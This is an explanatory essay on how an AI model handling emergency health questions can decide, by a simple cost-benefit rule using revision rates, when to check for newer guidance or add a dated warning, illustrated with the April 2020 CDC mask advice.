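If one answer in a hundred is out of date, a warning on every answer is irrelevant 99 times out of 100, and people will probably learn to skip it, even when the answer is out of date. A warning can also do harm when the answer is correct. A parent who reads that advice on the measles vaccine "may be out of date" might put off a vaccination that both the CDC and the paediatricians' academy recommend.

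OpenAI has changed the Model Spec several times since October 2025. On August 18, 2026, it added a section, "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to the release notes. On October 29, it reorganised the document around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of these is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

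Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, so OpenAI's policy is probably still to check where possible and warn where it matters. Mowshowitz also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with hard cases. The same criticism applies to the older Paraguay example. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as partly a target for its models, so ChatGPT may not follow every rule in it.

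### A rule for checking and warning

The best policy for emergency guidance is to look the answer up first, give the date of the advice, and add a warning only when the assistant couldn't check or found nothing recent. An operator can use a simple rule to decide when a check is worth the trouble. Let p be the chance that the answer has changed since the assistant's information was current, H the harm of giving the old answer, and C the cost of checking. The assistant should check when

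p × H > C

The same rule applies to a warning if everyone who reads it acts on it. If only a share a of readers do, the warning prevents only that share of the harm, and it is worth adding when

p × H × a > C

Here C is the cost of the warning, which includes the reader's time and any doubt it casts on a correct answer.

The operator can estimate p from the change rate. If revisions arrive at random at a rate of r a month, the chance of at least one in t months is

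1 − e^(−rt)

WHO's mask guidance was revised 0.47 times a month on average. At that rate, the chance of at least one revision is about 37 percent after one month and 94 percent after six. But a revision may not change the answer to a given question. If one revision in seven did, the rate for that answer would be 0.067 a month, and the chance of a change would be 6 percent after one month and 33 percent after six.

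Suppose an outdated answer does as much harm as wasting an hour (3,600 seconds) of the user's time. A check takes five seconds, so it is worthwhile when p is above 5/3,600, or 0.14 percent. A warning takes three seconds to read and, as in the earlier example, 3.6 percent of readers act on it, so it is worthwhile when p is above 3/(3,600 × 0.036), or 2.3 percent.

| Age of the information | Chance of any revision | Chance that this answer changed | Check? | Warn if unable to check? |
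|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.06% | 0.01% | No | No |
| One day | 1.5% | 0.2% | Yes | No |
| One week | 10% | 1.5% | Yes | No |
| One month | 37% | 6% | Yes | Yes |
| Six months | 94% | 33% | Yes | Yes |

The figures are invented, but checking would still be better than warning with any similar set, because a check helps every user and a warning helps only those who act on it. The calculation assumes that a check finds the current advice rather than an old page.

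The age in the first column is the time since the assistant's source was last known to be current. For an answer from an index, the age starts at the crawler's last visit to the agency's own page. For an answer from a model's weights, it starts at the effective cutoff, or at the stated cutoff if nobody has measured the effective one. In December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra's weights are in the last row even if its effective cutoff is as recent as its stated one.

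An average revision rate is too low for the busiest weeks of an emergency. If an agency revised its guidance every three days, and one revision in seven still affected the answer, p would be about 0.2 percent after an hour and 5 percent after a day. At that rate, the assistant should check even a page it copied an hour ago, and warn about a day-old page if it can't check. Once an agency has announced a change to the advice in question, p is close to 1 and the assistant doesn't need to estimate it.

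The model doesn't have to judge its own knowledge, because the operator's software can use the date it last copied a page and the model's cutoff to calculate p, then tell the model whether to search or add a warning. The operator still has to choose H, and should set it much higher for advice about the dose of a medicine than for advice about wearing a mask in a shop. Even when H is high, if someone describes a life-threatening symptom, the assistant should put the advice to call an ambulance before any warning.

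### One question with three wordings

Suppose someone in Ohio asked "Do I need a mask in a shop?" on Saturday, April 4, 2020. The first two assistants below have information only up to Thursday and can't search, but the third can search.

| Kind of answer | Wording |
|---|---|
| Vague warning | No, healthy people don't need a mask. This information may be out of date. |
| Dated warning | On April 2, 2020, the CDC's advice was that healthy people didn't need a mask. I can't check whether it has changed since then. |
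| Dated answer with a link | Yes, the CDC has recommended a cloth face covering in places such as grocery stores since April 3, 2020, except for children under two. [Link to the CDC's recommendation] |

The vague warning follows a wrong answer stated in the present tense. It leaves the reader to guess whether the information is two days or two years old, and the same warning could appear under the correct answer about N95s.

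The dated warning is true, and a reader who had heard about Friday evening's announcement could see at once that the answer came from before it. But someone who hadn't heard might still go shopping without a mask, so this wording is a fallback for an assistant that can't search.

The third answer is correct, and the link lets the reader confirm it. If the search had found only Thursday's page, the assistant should have given that page's date, used the second wording, and linked to the agency's main page on the subject. The old page might not have led the reader to the CDC's new document.

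Full dates also help when an answer is shown again after the day it was written. If a cache served the dated warning again on April 20, it would still be accurate about April 2, whereas an answer that began "As of today" would have been false from the day after it was written.
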